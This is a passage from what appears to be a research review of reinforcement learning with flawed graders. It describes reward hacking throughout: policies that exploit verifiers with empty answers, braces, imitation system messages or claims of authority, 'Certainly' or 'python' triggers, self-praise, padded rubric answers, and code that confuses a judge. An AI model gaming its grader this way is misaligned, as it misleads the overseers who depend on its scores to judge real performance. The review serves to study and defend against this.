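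All of this evidence comes from one 1.5-billion-parameter policy, trained for 300 steps on math problems with whole-number answers. The researchers looked for 14 patterns they already knew, and a larger policy might find others. They also had to plant the patterns, so the experiments don't show how a policy comes to write its first empty answers in ordinary training. Huang and colleagues planted nothing, and their policy still found the brace. Their batches of 8,192 responses may be part of the reason. At the rate seen in Lyu and colleagues' starting policy, a batch that size would contain about one instance of the 14 patterns.

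### Blocking a single exploit

Lyu and colleagues simulated the obvious repair, a rule that rejects the flawed answer, by repeating four of their runs with one pattern blocked. In two runs they blocked the pattern that the grader accepted most often, but the policy had been exploiting a different pattern and did so again. In the other two they blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited, and it switched to another one, taking only 10 and 20 steps longer than before.

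Exposure correctly predicted which exploit the policy learned in three of the four blocked runs, while the false-positive rate predicted it in none. In the other run, exposure predicted an imitation system message, but the policy learned to claim authority. The grader accepted the system message on 30% of problems, barely above its 26% acceptance rate for ordinary responses at the start, so a response containing the message had almost no advantage over the rest of its group.

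The same comparison explains why one exploit sometimes replaces another. A pattern becomes more common when the grader accepts it more often than the group's average. Early in training, most responses in the group are real attempts, so the average is low and many patterns can beat it. Once an exploit fills the group, the average rises to that exploit's acceptance rate, and only a pattern that the grader accepts more often can displace it. In one run, an opening brace took over at step 40, and "Thought process:", which the grader accepted more often, began to take over at step 50. Exposure describes the policy before training, so it doesn't predict this second stage.

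### Why exploitation needed hard questions

All 12 main runs in which the policy exploited the grader used hard questions, which the original model had solved once or twice in eight tries. No policy exploited the grader when trained on easy questions, which the original model had solved five to seven times in eight. Some patterns in the easy runs had as many as 9.4 rewarded copies per step, three times as many as in the worked example.

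If a grader accepts a share *q* of the eight responses in a group, each accepted response gets an advantage of

$$A=\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

This is the GRPO advantage again. The 7/8 comes from dividing by the sample standard deviation, which makes the values about 6% smaller than in the first section's table. Early in training, the vulnerable graders accepted 19% to 23% of responses to hard questions and 61% to 67% of responses to easy ones. An accepted exploit has an advantage of about 1.9 on hard questions (q = 0.2) and about 0.7 on easy ones (q = 0.64).

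A smaller advantage would only slow an exploit down, so this can't be the whole explanation. The grader also rejects the exploit some of the time, and each rejection pushes it down. Averaged over both outcomes, its advantage is proportional to

$$\frac{\text{FPR}-q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

where FPR is the grader's false-positive rate for that pattern. For a pattern that the grader accepts 60% of the time, this comes to +1.0 on the hard questions and −0.08 on the easy ones. Real attempts at an easy question earn slightly more than the exploit does, so training discourages the exploit. When Lyu and colleagues replaced exposure with propensity times this quantity, they separated exploited patterns from unexploited ones a little better, mostly because the new score ranked patterns on easy questions lower.

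The hard and easy questions also came partly from different datasets, which may account for some of the difference. But the arithmetic alone suggests that a flawed grader is most dangerous on questions the policy rarely answers correctly. Rule-based verifiers also discard the most useful training signal on these questions, so developers have the most reason to use a grader for them.

### Random errors and repeated errors

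Grader errors look much less serious in other experiments. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B to write short Python programs and corrupted the unit-test results that served as its reward. Each time a question came up, they inverted, with a set probability, every test result for the whole group of responses. The policy trained on clean results scored 0.890 on average late in training. With up to 20% of groups inverted, the score stayed within one percentage point of the clean score, and at 30% it was two points lower. It dropped substantially from 40% upwards. The test set had only 90 problems, and the 95% interval for the difference from clean training at 20% noise runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better.

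Some algebra shows why so much noise does so little harm. Inverting every reward in a group reverses the sign of every advantage, so the average advantage under noise is

$$\mathbb{E}[A']=(1-p)A+p(-A)=(1-2p)A$$

At p = 0.2, the average update points in the same direction as usual and is 60% of its usual size. It reaches zero only at p = 0.5. The scaling isn't exact in practice because the full algorithm limits the size of each update. Inverting single responses instead of whole groups disrupts the comparisons within a group, and it lowered scores somewhat more. At 10% noise, the best score was 0.864 with single responses inverted, compared with 0.891 for whole groups and 0.900 with no noise, though the 0.864 comes from only two runs.

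In both cases, random errors favour no particular wrong answer. If the checker inverts each verdict with probability *p*, a wrong answer earns an average reward of *p* and a right one earns 1 − *p*, so as long as *p* is below one half, the policy can raise its average reward only by being right more often. But if a grader accepts an opening brace on 63% of problems, the policy can exploit that error repeatedly by answering with a brace. This earns 0.63 on average, whereas a real attempt at a hard question earns about 0.2. Longer training averages out random errors but gives the policy more chances to find and exploit a systematic one.

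Plesner and colleagues note that their controlled noise doesn't model persistent blind spots. They also tried two language-model graders, which read the code and predicted whether it would pass each test. With a 30-billion-parameter grader, the policy's best score was 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter grader, the score peaked at 0.704 after 39 steps and fell to 0.652, while the grader's reward kept rising. Both graders accepted more than 90% of the passing results. They did only one training run with each grader and didn't identify a specific exploit, but the pattern looks like reward hacking.

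Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared the two kinds of error. They trained two models on sums of decimal numbers, where a program can compute the exact answer, and built specific errors into the checker. With a perfect checker, accuracy rose from about 20% to 90%.

| Error in the checker | What the policy learned to do | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random: accepts 20% of wrong answers or rejects 50% of right ones | solve the sums | rises late, to a similar level |
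| Rejects right answers in one common format | avoid the format | rises late, to a similar level |
| Rejects right answers written in English | answer in Chinese, or add repeated words that confuse the language detector | rises later still |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | give approximate answers | stops at a lower level |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | open with "Certainly", then mostly correct working | stops at a lower level |
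| Accepts any response containing "python" | write code and invent its output | collapses to near zero |

Wrongful rejections, even systematic ones, only slowed training, because the policy learned to avoid whatever triggered them. The exception would be a checker that rejected every answer in some field, where the policy would learn nothing. Wrongful acceptances were worse because the policy learned to trigger them. The false-positive rate for answers close to the right one rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. Almost every response then earned a reward, and training stalled.

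Neither "Certainly" nor "python" is evidence that a sum is correct, but only rewarding "python" destroyed the policy. Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to how the policy tends to answer when it uses each word. They measure this with a trigger's conditional advantage, which is the average true advantage of the responses that contain it. Responses that begin with "Certainly" usually go on to work out the sum. Those that mention Python tend to contain a program that the model cannot run, followed by a made-up result, so rewarding the word reinforces a bad method.

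In further runs with three-token phrases as triggers, common phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, and those with a positive one led to a plateau. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage mostly died out. An opening brace in place of an answer has nearly the lowest possible conditional advantage, so by this account it should matter only if the policy writes it often enough. This fits the minimum exposure that Lyu and colleagues observed.

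The checker's error rate at the start of training was a poor predictor of how good the final policy would be. When Egashira and colleagues narrowed the tolerance so that the checker accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, the checker made strictly fewer errors, but the policy ended up worse. The policy seems to have learned to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

Using a perfect checker at every tenth step fixed most of the plateaus. The policy rewarded for "python" still collapsed, though more slowly, and preventing the collapse required the perfect checker at every second step.

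### When questions share the same wrong answer

A grader's flaw may affect one question, such as accepting a particular wrong number, or hundreds, such as accepting an opening brace. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) studied this difference using a policy with about 100,000 parameters that learns the 64 products of the digits 2 to 9. Its answer is always one of 100 two-digit strings, so they could compute the probability of every answer at every step instead of sampling. For each question, the checker accepted the right product and one wrong string. This kept its false-positive rate fixed while they varied only how many questions shared the same wrong string.

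Before training, about 13% of the rewarded probability belonged to wrong answers. When each question had its own wrong string, training cut this share to 2.5%, and true accuracy reached 97.4%. When all 64 questions shared one wrong string, the wrong share ended at 16% on average and accuracy at 84%. The final wrong share in the shared case varied from 2% to 56% over ten runs, with a median below the starting value. The difference between the two cases was much larger under sampled GRPO, where the wrong share fell by 10 percentage points with separate strings and rose by 66 with a shared one.

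This happens because the questions share parameters. When the grader accepts the string on one question, training makes the string more likely on the others too, while a rejection makes it less likely. To test this, Li and colleagues gave every question its own copy of the network. The number of questions sharing a string then made almost no difference, and accuracy stayed at 95.9% even when all of them shared it.

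In a simplified version of that analysis, training on the other questions makes a wrong string more likely when the share of questions on which the grader accepts it exceeds the policy's current pass rate. Lyu and colleagues derived nearly the same condition from the advantage formula, since the false-positive rate of a fixed string is the share of questions on which the grader accepts it. The pass rate rises during training, so the policy may take up a moderately successful exploit early and drop it later. Training keeps favoring an exploit that works on 90% of questions until the policy itself is right 90% of the time.

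Li and colleagues then compared two repairs to a checker that had both kinds of flaw. One removed the common wrong string and the other removed the separate ones, and each eliminated the same number of accepted errors. Removing the common string left the policy at 98.7% accuracy, while removing the separate ones left it at 90.9%. Tripling the learning rate widened this gap from 7.8 points to 38. Sharing parameters across questions probably doesn't account for most of the 7.8-point gap, because a policy with separate parameters for each question also showed a gap of 6 points. But the 38-point gap is hard to explain without sharing.

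The experiment differs greatly from a language model grading another model's answers. The researchers planted the wrong strings themselves, and the results depended on the learning rate. Still, the empty answers in the audits are an extreme case of a shared error, since the same brace or phrase can be used as the answer to any question. A developer with time to fix only a few flaws should probably start with the ones that let such answers pass.

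### What a flawed checker costs

Outside mathematics and programming, researchers usually measure reward hacking with a second, stronger grader, which may have flaws of its own. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) use a task in which a program can score explanations exactly. The policy, a 4-billion-parameter model, sees a request to a computer system and the decision to allow or block it, and has to name which of ten features of the request led to the decision. Because the access rules are a program, the researchers could list every minimal set of features that determines the decision. The true score rises when an explanation names features that matter and falls when it names others.

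They trained the policy for 150 steps against this exact score and against several degraded versions of it. Before training it scored 0.731. Where the table gives two numbers, they come from two runs:

| Reward during training | True score afterwards |
|---|---|
| Exact score | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Whether the named features are enough to settle the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Credit for relevant features, no penalty for others | 0.692 |
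| Whether the stated decision is right | 0.714 |
| Exact score with 5% random error per feature | 0.821 |
| Exact score with 15% random error per feature | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Exact score based on rules with one rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
| A language model identifies the named features | 0.865 |

The second reward has a loophole, because a list of all ten features always settles the decision. The policy learned to name about eight features where three would do. The reward on unseen cases reached 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Rewarding only the decision failed because nearly every response already stated the right one, so 137 of the 150 steps had no differences in reward to learn from.

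Random error at 15% did about as much damage as the loophole. This need not contradict Plesner and colleagues, because a 15% error rate on each of ten features affects about 80% of the explanations, and the noise changes the order of responses within a group. Random error is also easier to notice, because the reported reward fell well below the true score under random error but looked nearly perfect with the loophole.

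Neither the checker with the missing rule nor the language model did measurable harm, though the language-model result rests on one run. Both gave wrong scores but mostly ranked better explanations above worse ones, and ranking is what matters when GRPO compares responses within a group. Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often each checker prefers the worse of two explanations, then multiplied that rate by the share of training steps in which rewards within a group differed. The product tracked the harm closely in the first set of runs. At the same value of the product, checkers that scored too generously lowered the true score about 2.3 times as much as those that scored too harshly. The team measured misranking for this comparison only after those runs had finished, so the comparison was not a prediction.

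The effect was smaller when the team repeated the work with different software. On the first system, checking only whether the features were enough lowered the policy's true score by 0.218 compared with using the exact reward. On the second, the loss ranged from 0.017 to 0.096 across ten runs and was statistically clear in seven of them. The team tested several explanations for the difference, but none held up. The effect was in the same direction in every run, and generous checkers again did more harm. The most harmful checker on the second system gave credit for every relevant feature and deducted nothing for irrelevant ones.

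## Graders that score long answers against a rubric

When developers reward long answers, such as medical advice or a scientific explanation, they also tend to give credit for relevant content and deduct little for the rest. They write a rubric for each question, or have a language model write one, and give each criterion a weight. The grader marks each criterion as met or not met, and a program adds up the weights of the criteria that were met. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), an early paper on the method, treats checking a final answer as a rubric with a single criterion.

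Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the reward as

$$R=\frac{\sum_{w_k>0}w_k\,g_k+\sum_{w_k<0}|w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k|w_k|}$$

where *w<sub>k</sub>* is the weight of criterion *k*, and *g<sub>k</sub>* is 1 if the grader decides that the criterion holds and 0 if not. A negative weight marks something to avoid, such as a false claim, and the response earns that weight when the grader doesn't find it. GRPO then compares the rewards within each group as before.

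### Credit for something the response doesn't do

Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, give the example of a patient who asks how often to go for check-ups after a stent procedure, and whether the schedule varies by region. One criterion required the response to ask where the patient lives. The response only noted that guidelines differ between regions, and the grader gave it credit anyway. Suppose the whole rubric has three criteria, and the response also says that chest pain needs urgent care:

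| Criterion | Weight | Really met? | Grader's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says how often check-ups usually take place | 5 | no | not met |
| Asks where the patient lives | 3 | no | met |
| Names a symptom that needs urgent care | 2 | yes | met |

The response deserves 0.2 but gets 0.5, the same score as a response that only answers the patient's main question. In a group of four where one other response deserves 0.2 and the remaining two deserve 0.5, correct grading would give it an advantage of −1.00. This one mistake changes the advantage to +0.58, so training reinforces an evasive reply.

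To test how much such verdicts depend on the required content, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 responses that had earned credit for a criterion during training. They had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met the criterion and keep any general remarks. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit 82.0% of the time, and GPT-5.4-mini 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 instead deleted the general remarks and kept the required content, GPT-4o-mini gave credit 93.1% of the time, and GPT-5.4-mini 95.0%. The required content made surprisingly little difference to GPT-4o-mini's verdicts, though some deletions may have been incomplete.

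These are grader errors, and a more accurate grader would withhold the credit for asking about location. But a rubric can also omit something that matters. If a response met all three criteria and then told the patient to stop taking blood thinners, which can be fatal soon after a stent procedure, even a flawless grader would give it a reward of 1.

### Training against a weak and a strong grader

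Mahmoud and colleagues designed their study to measure grader error and rubric omission separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical questions and, in other runs, on 19,806 science questions. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a public collection that language models helped to write. For each subject, they trained once with a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B), keeping all other settings the same.

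A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the responses again with the same rubrics. Any gap between the grader's score and the panel's therefore comes from the verdicts. On responses from the untrained policy, the two graders compared with the panel's majority vote as follows:

| Grader | Medical: agrees with panel | Medical: credits what the panel rejects | Science: agrees | Science: credits what the panel rejects |
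|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 75.8% | 19.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 92.1% | 5.5% |

During training, the reward from GPT-4o-mini kept climbing, while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. With GPT-OSS-120B, the two scores stayed close together. The researchers also tested the medical policies on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians:

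| Training step | Panel's score, weak grader | HealthBench, weak grader | HealthBench, strong grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.246 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 100 | 0.332 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
| 200 | 0.365 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 350 | 0.379 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.360 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

By step 450, the policy trained with the weak grader had lost about a fifth of its gain on HealthBench, while the other policy had kept nearly all of its gain.

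Every 25 steps, the team also calculated the share, by weight, of newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. With the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. The share also rises when genuine improvements run out, so an increase doesn't prove that the policy was finding new exploits. In medical runs, policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern as the one with 7 billion, with the share starting near 39% and rising by about 25 points.

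The panel is also an imperfect standard. Measured against human experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each subject, its members had F1 scores (a measure of accuracy that weights passes and fails equally) of 79 to 81, while GPT-4o-mini scored 76 and 75. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80, within the panel's range. Some of the credit the panel rejected in the strong-grader runs may therefore have been deserved.

A later study from the same company, Scale AI, found a larger gap with newer policies. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score the same responses to the harder HealthBench questions. The score Claude gave peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's rose to 72%. Nearly all the disagreement came from GPT-4o-mini giving credit that Claude rejected.

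Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no panel. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled ten responses to each question, and measured how probable the same policy would find those responses without the rubric:

$$\Delta=\text{mean}\big[\log\pi(o\mid x)-\log\pi(o\mid x,C)\big]$$

Here *o* is a response, *x* the question and *C* the rubric, and the log-probabilities are averages per token. The closer Δ is to zero, the more the policy already writes as it would with the rubric in view. Across the four main runs, Δ followed the panel's score closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of it. With the weak grader, the training reward gave no such signal to stop. (The likelihood rewards in later sections use the policy's own probabilities to train it.)

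### What graders get wrong

The four runs produced 53,447 cases in which the grader gave credit and the whole panel refused it. GPT-5.4 wrote a one-sentence explanation of each mistake, and a smaller model sorted the explanations:

- In 36% of cases, the grader gave full credit for part of a requirement. It might accept two symptoms where the criterion required three, or a recommendation without the comparison that should go with it.
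- In 35%, it treated something unstated as stated, for example by inferring a claim from context or by not noticing that the reason for a recommendation was missing.
- In 29%, it matched too loosely, accepting a related concept or any text on the right topic.

The weak grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same for both graders and barely changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the mistakes reflect limits of rubric grading in general. However, the same models explained and sorted every case, which may have made the graders look more alike.

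None of these cases shows which of a grader's many preferences the policy was responding to. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore planted the preferences themselves. One copy of Qwen3.5-27B scored each response against the rubric, and another copy checked for a chosen feature. The training reward was the first score plus a bonus of 0.5 if the feature was present:

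$$J_{\text{biased}}=J_{\text{unbiased}}+0.5\,b$$

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on HealthBench or on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks. The four planted features were particular words, a warm closing phrase, praise for the response itself, and a fixed layout. They defined the start of hacking as the step by which the biased reward had diverged from the clean one and the planted feature had become common in high-scoring responses.

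| Task | Planted preference | Hacking begins at step | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | warm closing phrase | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | fixed layout | 301 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |
| VerInstruct | warm closing phrase | never | – |
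| HealthBench | fixed layout | never | – |

The odds ratio compares how often the feature appeared in good and poor responses during the first 60 steps. A value below 1 means it was more common in poor ones. Within each task, the policy was slower to exploit features with lower ratios. Wang and colleagues suggest that when a feature tends to accompany good work, training reinforces the two together. This pattern is plausible but not established, because there were only six runs and the ratios shift somewhat with the number of steps counted. Wang and colleagues attribute the lack of hacking in two runs to the rarity of the features in those tasks, which agrees with the role of exposure in the previous section.

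Once the policy found a feature, its use usually rose by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps. Use of the fixed layout rose more slowly, probably because it was harder to produce. When the researchers asked the untrained policy for each feature, it produced the layout 66% of the time and the other three at least 95% of the time.

The damage from reward hacking varied. On a separate test of instruction following, the policy scored 31.7 before training, 33.3 after training on the clean reward, and only 23.7 after learning to praise itself. On HealthBench, the policy that learned to use particular words improved from 42.8 to 44.4, but training on the clean reward raised the score to 47.4. A developer who compared the hacked policy only with its starting point would have missed this 3-point shortfall.

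### What the rubric leaves out

If grader error were the only problem, a policy trained with the strong grader should write better responses than it did before training. To check, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the final medical policy with the untrained one. With the rubric in hand, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions. Without it, the same three models preferred the untrained policy on 78.4%. Their average scores without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, were:

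| Quality | Untrained | Trained with the strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The strong grader reduced the harm. In medicine, overall quality fell by about 1 point with the strong grader and by 2.3 points with the weak one. In science, it fell by 0.3 and 1.7 points, respectively. But even the best of the four policies won only 37.6% of comparisons with its untrained version.

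This is probably because about 90% of the rubrics' weight goes to things a response should contain, and less than 9% to errors or other things it should avoid. Training with the strong grader raised the share of required content that the panel found from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the score for avoiding faults fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Rubric writers can easily list facts that belong in an answer, but not every way it might mislead. In one example from *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026), the evidence could not settle the question, yet the rubric gave 64 more points to a response that stated a probability of exactly 0.0% than to an honest one.

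The size of the loss depends on the instructions given to the judges. The panel was instructed to score a long response with several errors below a shorter, accurate one, which counts against the trained policy's style. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of its own trained policies beat the untrained version in 20.7% of comparisons under the panel's instructions and in 88.6% under another paper's.

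*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) provides evidence that doesn't rely on those instructions. In its experiments, training Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics raised the model's score on HealthBench's detailed criteria from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a separate set of criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as stating an emergency referral clearly. The same judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, gave both scores. Given only the words "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for that case.

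Length is an obvious possible explanation, since responses in the medical run with the strong grader nearly tripled, from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Mahmoud and colleagues showed that length can't explain the changes in Δ, because responses grew most in the weak-grader runs, where Δ stalled. To test whether length explains the fall in quality, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* halved the maximum length during training. The policy's responses became 42% shorter, but the score on the physicians' criteria was still only 27.1.

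Adding the missing criteria sounds like the natural repair, but it barely helped when Ryu and colleagues tried it. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the RubricHub medical questions with several versions of the reward:

| Reward | Required content found | Preferred to untrained policy | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard rubric | 35.7% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Plus two general criteria: necessary and factually correct | 37.6% | 4.3% | 8,457 |
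| More weight on things to avoid | 36.4% | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| Rubric score combined with precision | 32.5% | 68.0% | 3,533 |

Precision here is the share of sentences in the response that are both correct and necessary for meeting the rubric. The reward is the harmonic mean of precision and the rubric score, so it is low if either is low. Adding one more relevant fact therefore no longer makes up for a page of padding.

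*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* blames the weighted sum for the same reason. A policy can miss the emergency referral and make up the points with easier advice, such as a reminder to drink water. The researchers grouped the existing criteria, keeping their wording, and gave credit only if an answer met every criterion in a group. This raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 34.9, recovering about a third of the loss without changing what the rubric covers. The problem also depends on the subject. Two judges working without a rubric both preferred the untrained policy in medicine but almost always preferred the trained one in creative writing.

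## Making graders more robust, and what they cost to run

Regrouping a rubric's criteria changes how the verdicts are combined, but each verdict still depends on the grader. For questions with a reference answer, researchers have tried to improve the verdicts by changing the grader's training data, output format or size, or by adding other checks around it. Most of these repairs did well in their developers' tests, but only some of those tests involved training a policy against the repaired grader, which is the setting where the worst failures had appeared.

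### Rules before the grader

In the hybrid check that Huang and colleagues used, the grader judges only the answers that a rule-based verifier has rejected.

The table averages results over four sets of mathematics answers:

| Grader | Recall alone | Recall after rules | Precision after rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (rules only) | 92.9% | – | 99.5% |
| Untuned 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model | 76.1% | 95.7% | 98.0% |
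| xVerify, 3 billion parameters | 95.2% | 98.1% | 99.4% |
| General-Verifier | 97.2% | 98.8% | 99.1% |

The untuned model rejects almost a quarter of correct answers when it is used alone, which is much worse than the rules. Huang and colleagues think small models overthink easy comparisons. The same model becomes useful when the rules handle those comparisons.

The rules also save grading calls, though not many on hard questions. If the rules accept 93% of the policy's correct answers, the grader has to check 54 of every 100 answers when the policy is right half the time, and 88 when it is right once in eight tries.

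The hybrid check does little about hacking, and the fine-tuned grader's runs collapsed even with rules in front of it.

*AutoVerifier* (Zhao, Shi and Shi, 2026) uses rules, written as short programs, that can reject some answers outright. The system runs a language-model grader, GPT-5.4 Mini, on 5,000 labelled examples, groups the grader's recurring mistakes, and writes programs to prevent some of them. Each program can return "correct" or "incorrect", or abstain. The system keeps a program only if it adds no errors on those examples. The grader judges the answers on which every program abstains.

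On four public benchmarks, the programs raised average accuracy from 91.3% to 93.1% and cut calls to the model by 32%. But the grader can't overrule a program, so a faulty program would make the same mistake every time, and a policy can learn to exploit repeated mistakes. The benchmarks contain fixed answers, so they don't test for this kind of exploitation.

### Retraining on opening sentences

Zhao and colleagues, who ran the audit of near-empty responses, tried to remove the weakness through training. They started with the 160,000 labelled answers used to train Multi-sub RM, the most robust of the existing graders in their audit. They sampled 20,000 of the questions, had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution to each, and kept only the first sentence. A typical one states that solving the problem requires finding two sets and then their intersection. They labelled all 20,000 sentences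 as wrong answers and fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on the combined data to produce the graders they call Master-RM.

The 7-billion-parameter version accepted none of the ten near-empty responses on Multi-subject RLVR. On NaturalReasoning, it still accepted a colon as the answer to 2.9% of questions, compared with 11.0% for Multi-sub RM. The 32-billion-parameter version did slightly worse, accepting a comma on 5.1% of NaturalReasoning questions. None of the ten test responses were among the added sentences, so the graders had learned something more general than a list of banned phrases.

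Adding so many negative examples didn't make the grader too strict. The smaller Master-RM and GPT-4o had a Cohen's kappa of 0.91 on 2,500 ordinary answers, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Its kappa with people was 0.90 on 500 of those answers.

Qwen2.5-72B labeled the original 160,000 answers, and it accepted two-thirds of the near-empty responses in the same audit. The smaller Multi-sub RM, trained on those labels, accepted only 1.1%, even without the extra sentences. A fragile grader can apparently provide the labels to train a robust one, if it labels examples it judges well. That is the most likely explanation here, because the training set consisted of real attempts, which Qwen2.5-72B judges well, so the labels didn't include its worst mistakes.

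Master-RM's extra training covers only the openings of solutions. Zhao and colleagues note that cues from the end of a reasoning trace, such as a remark about having checked the work, might also mislead a grader. The added sentences also do not resemble the claims of authority and mock explanations that fooled General-Verifier in the other audit.

### One-word verdicts in a training run

Huang and colleagues tested their most promising fix while training a policy. They ran the 3-billion-parameter version of xVerify, which outputs only a verdict, after the rule-based checks. They used the same policy and questions as in the first run in which their own fine-tuned grader had collapsed, and GPT-4o again scored the policy's answers separately.

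With xVerify as the grader, the training reward and GPT-4o's score never differed by more than 0.004, and the gap didn't grow. At step 550, about a hundred steps after the fine-tuned grader's run had gone wrong, the policy trained against xVerify scored 21.7% on the 2024 AIME. The best checkpoints from the other runs scored 15.3% with rules alone, 18.4% with General-Verifier and 20.4% with the untuned grader. The AIME has only 30 questions, so the narrow lead over the untuned grader means little, but training against xVerify clearly didn't hurt the policy.

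This is better evidence than a static audit because the policy had 550 steps to find a flaw. But it is a single run on mathematics. General-Verifier also showed no sign of hacking in its mathematics runs in the same study, but it later failed badly on other questions.

### A larger grader

Those failures came in Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, a study from Meta. The team built a training set called the Principia Collection, with 248,748 synthetic problems in graduate-level mathematics and physics. Every answer is an equation, an inequality, an interval, a set, a matrix or a piecewise function, and each can take many equivalent forms. The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small base model, with three different checkers, on Principia and also on DeepScaleR, whose answers are mostly numbers. The table gives the policy's average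 score across mathematics and science benchmarks:

| Checker during training | Trained on DeepScaleR | Trained on Principia |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| Rules | 28.7 | 16.3 |
| General-Verifier | 29.9 | 9.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 30.5 | 31.8 |

The choice of checker made little difference when the answers were numerical. With the harder answers, training with the rule-based checker barely improved the policy, and training with General-Verifier lowered the policy's score on the 2024 AIME from 12.5% to 0.4%. Aggarwal and colleagues attribute the drop to the grader's mistakes but don't identify a particular exploit. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI with about 120 billion parameters, was the only checker that worked well on both datasets.

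The grader may not have needed to be so large. The team also collected 168 pairs of answers on which a rule-based verifier and OpenAI's o3 disagreed, and had people judge whether the answers in each pair were equivalent. General-Verifier matched the human judgments on 82.7% of the pairs, GPT-OSS-120B on 95.2%, and Qwen3-4B, which has only 4 billion parameters, on 92.3%. The training comparison did not include Qwen3-4B as a grader, so it's unclear whether it would have done as well there. GPT-OSS-120B also had an advantage in that comparison, because the reference answers were chosen by majority vote among its own solutions.

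Another experiment in the same study is evidence against grader size being the main factor. The team used reinforcement learning to train a grader on responses from the policy it would later grade. This grader, which compared several responses with one another, produced better policies than GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model without this training.

A strong general model also failed to prevent hacking in *NOVER* (2025), which proposes a likelihood reward and tests graders for comparison. The policy, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, scored 29.2% before training when prompted to reason. Training it on general questions from the web, with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the grader and a lenient grading prompt, reduced this to 3.8%, because the policy learned to give vague answers that the grader accepted. A stricter grading prompt raised the result to 21.6%, still below the score before training. With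 a 3-billion-parameter policy, the strict prompt led to so few rewards that training failed altogether.

General-Verifier did somewhat better with the larger policy, at 30.0%, but that policy also learned to exploit it. The policy would write the first steps of a solution and ask the grader to finish the calculation. The grader would then solve the problem and accept the answer. Zhao and colleagues suspected the same failure in their audit, but here the policy had learned to provoke it.

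### A second check on an agent's messages

The next repair comes from *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), which tests agents in a simulated smartphone with email, a calendar and other apps. A program compares everything the agent changes with a list of reference actions. Details such as the identity of an email must match exactly, and a language-model judge compares free text, such as the body of a message.

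Giving the judge this narrow job greatly improves precision. On 450 hand-labelled attempts, the combined check had a precision of 99% and a recall of 95%. A language model judging the attempts without the program had a precision of 53%, so nearly half of the attempts it accepted were failures.

When the team used an early version of the combined check as a training reward, an agent still found a way past it. In search tasks, the only action to check is the agent's final message to the user. The agent learned to fill this message with increasingly complicated code. In one case, it wrote that it would count the events in a calendar, then gave nested template code instead of a count. The code confused the judge, which accepted the message.

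Froger and colleagues added a second judgement of the message's style, using the same criteria for every task. They saw no hacking in later experiments, but they give no figures. When Lyu and colleagues blocked one exploit, the policy soon found another. The style judgement may have held because a general requirement rules out many patterns at once. Catching a wrong answer written in ordinary prose still depends on the first judgement.

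### Auditing some of the accepted answers

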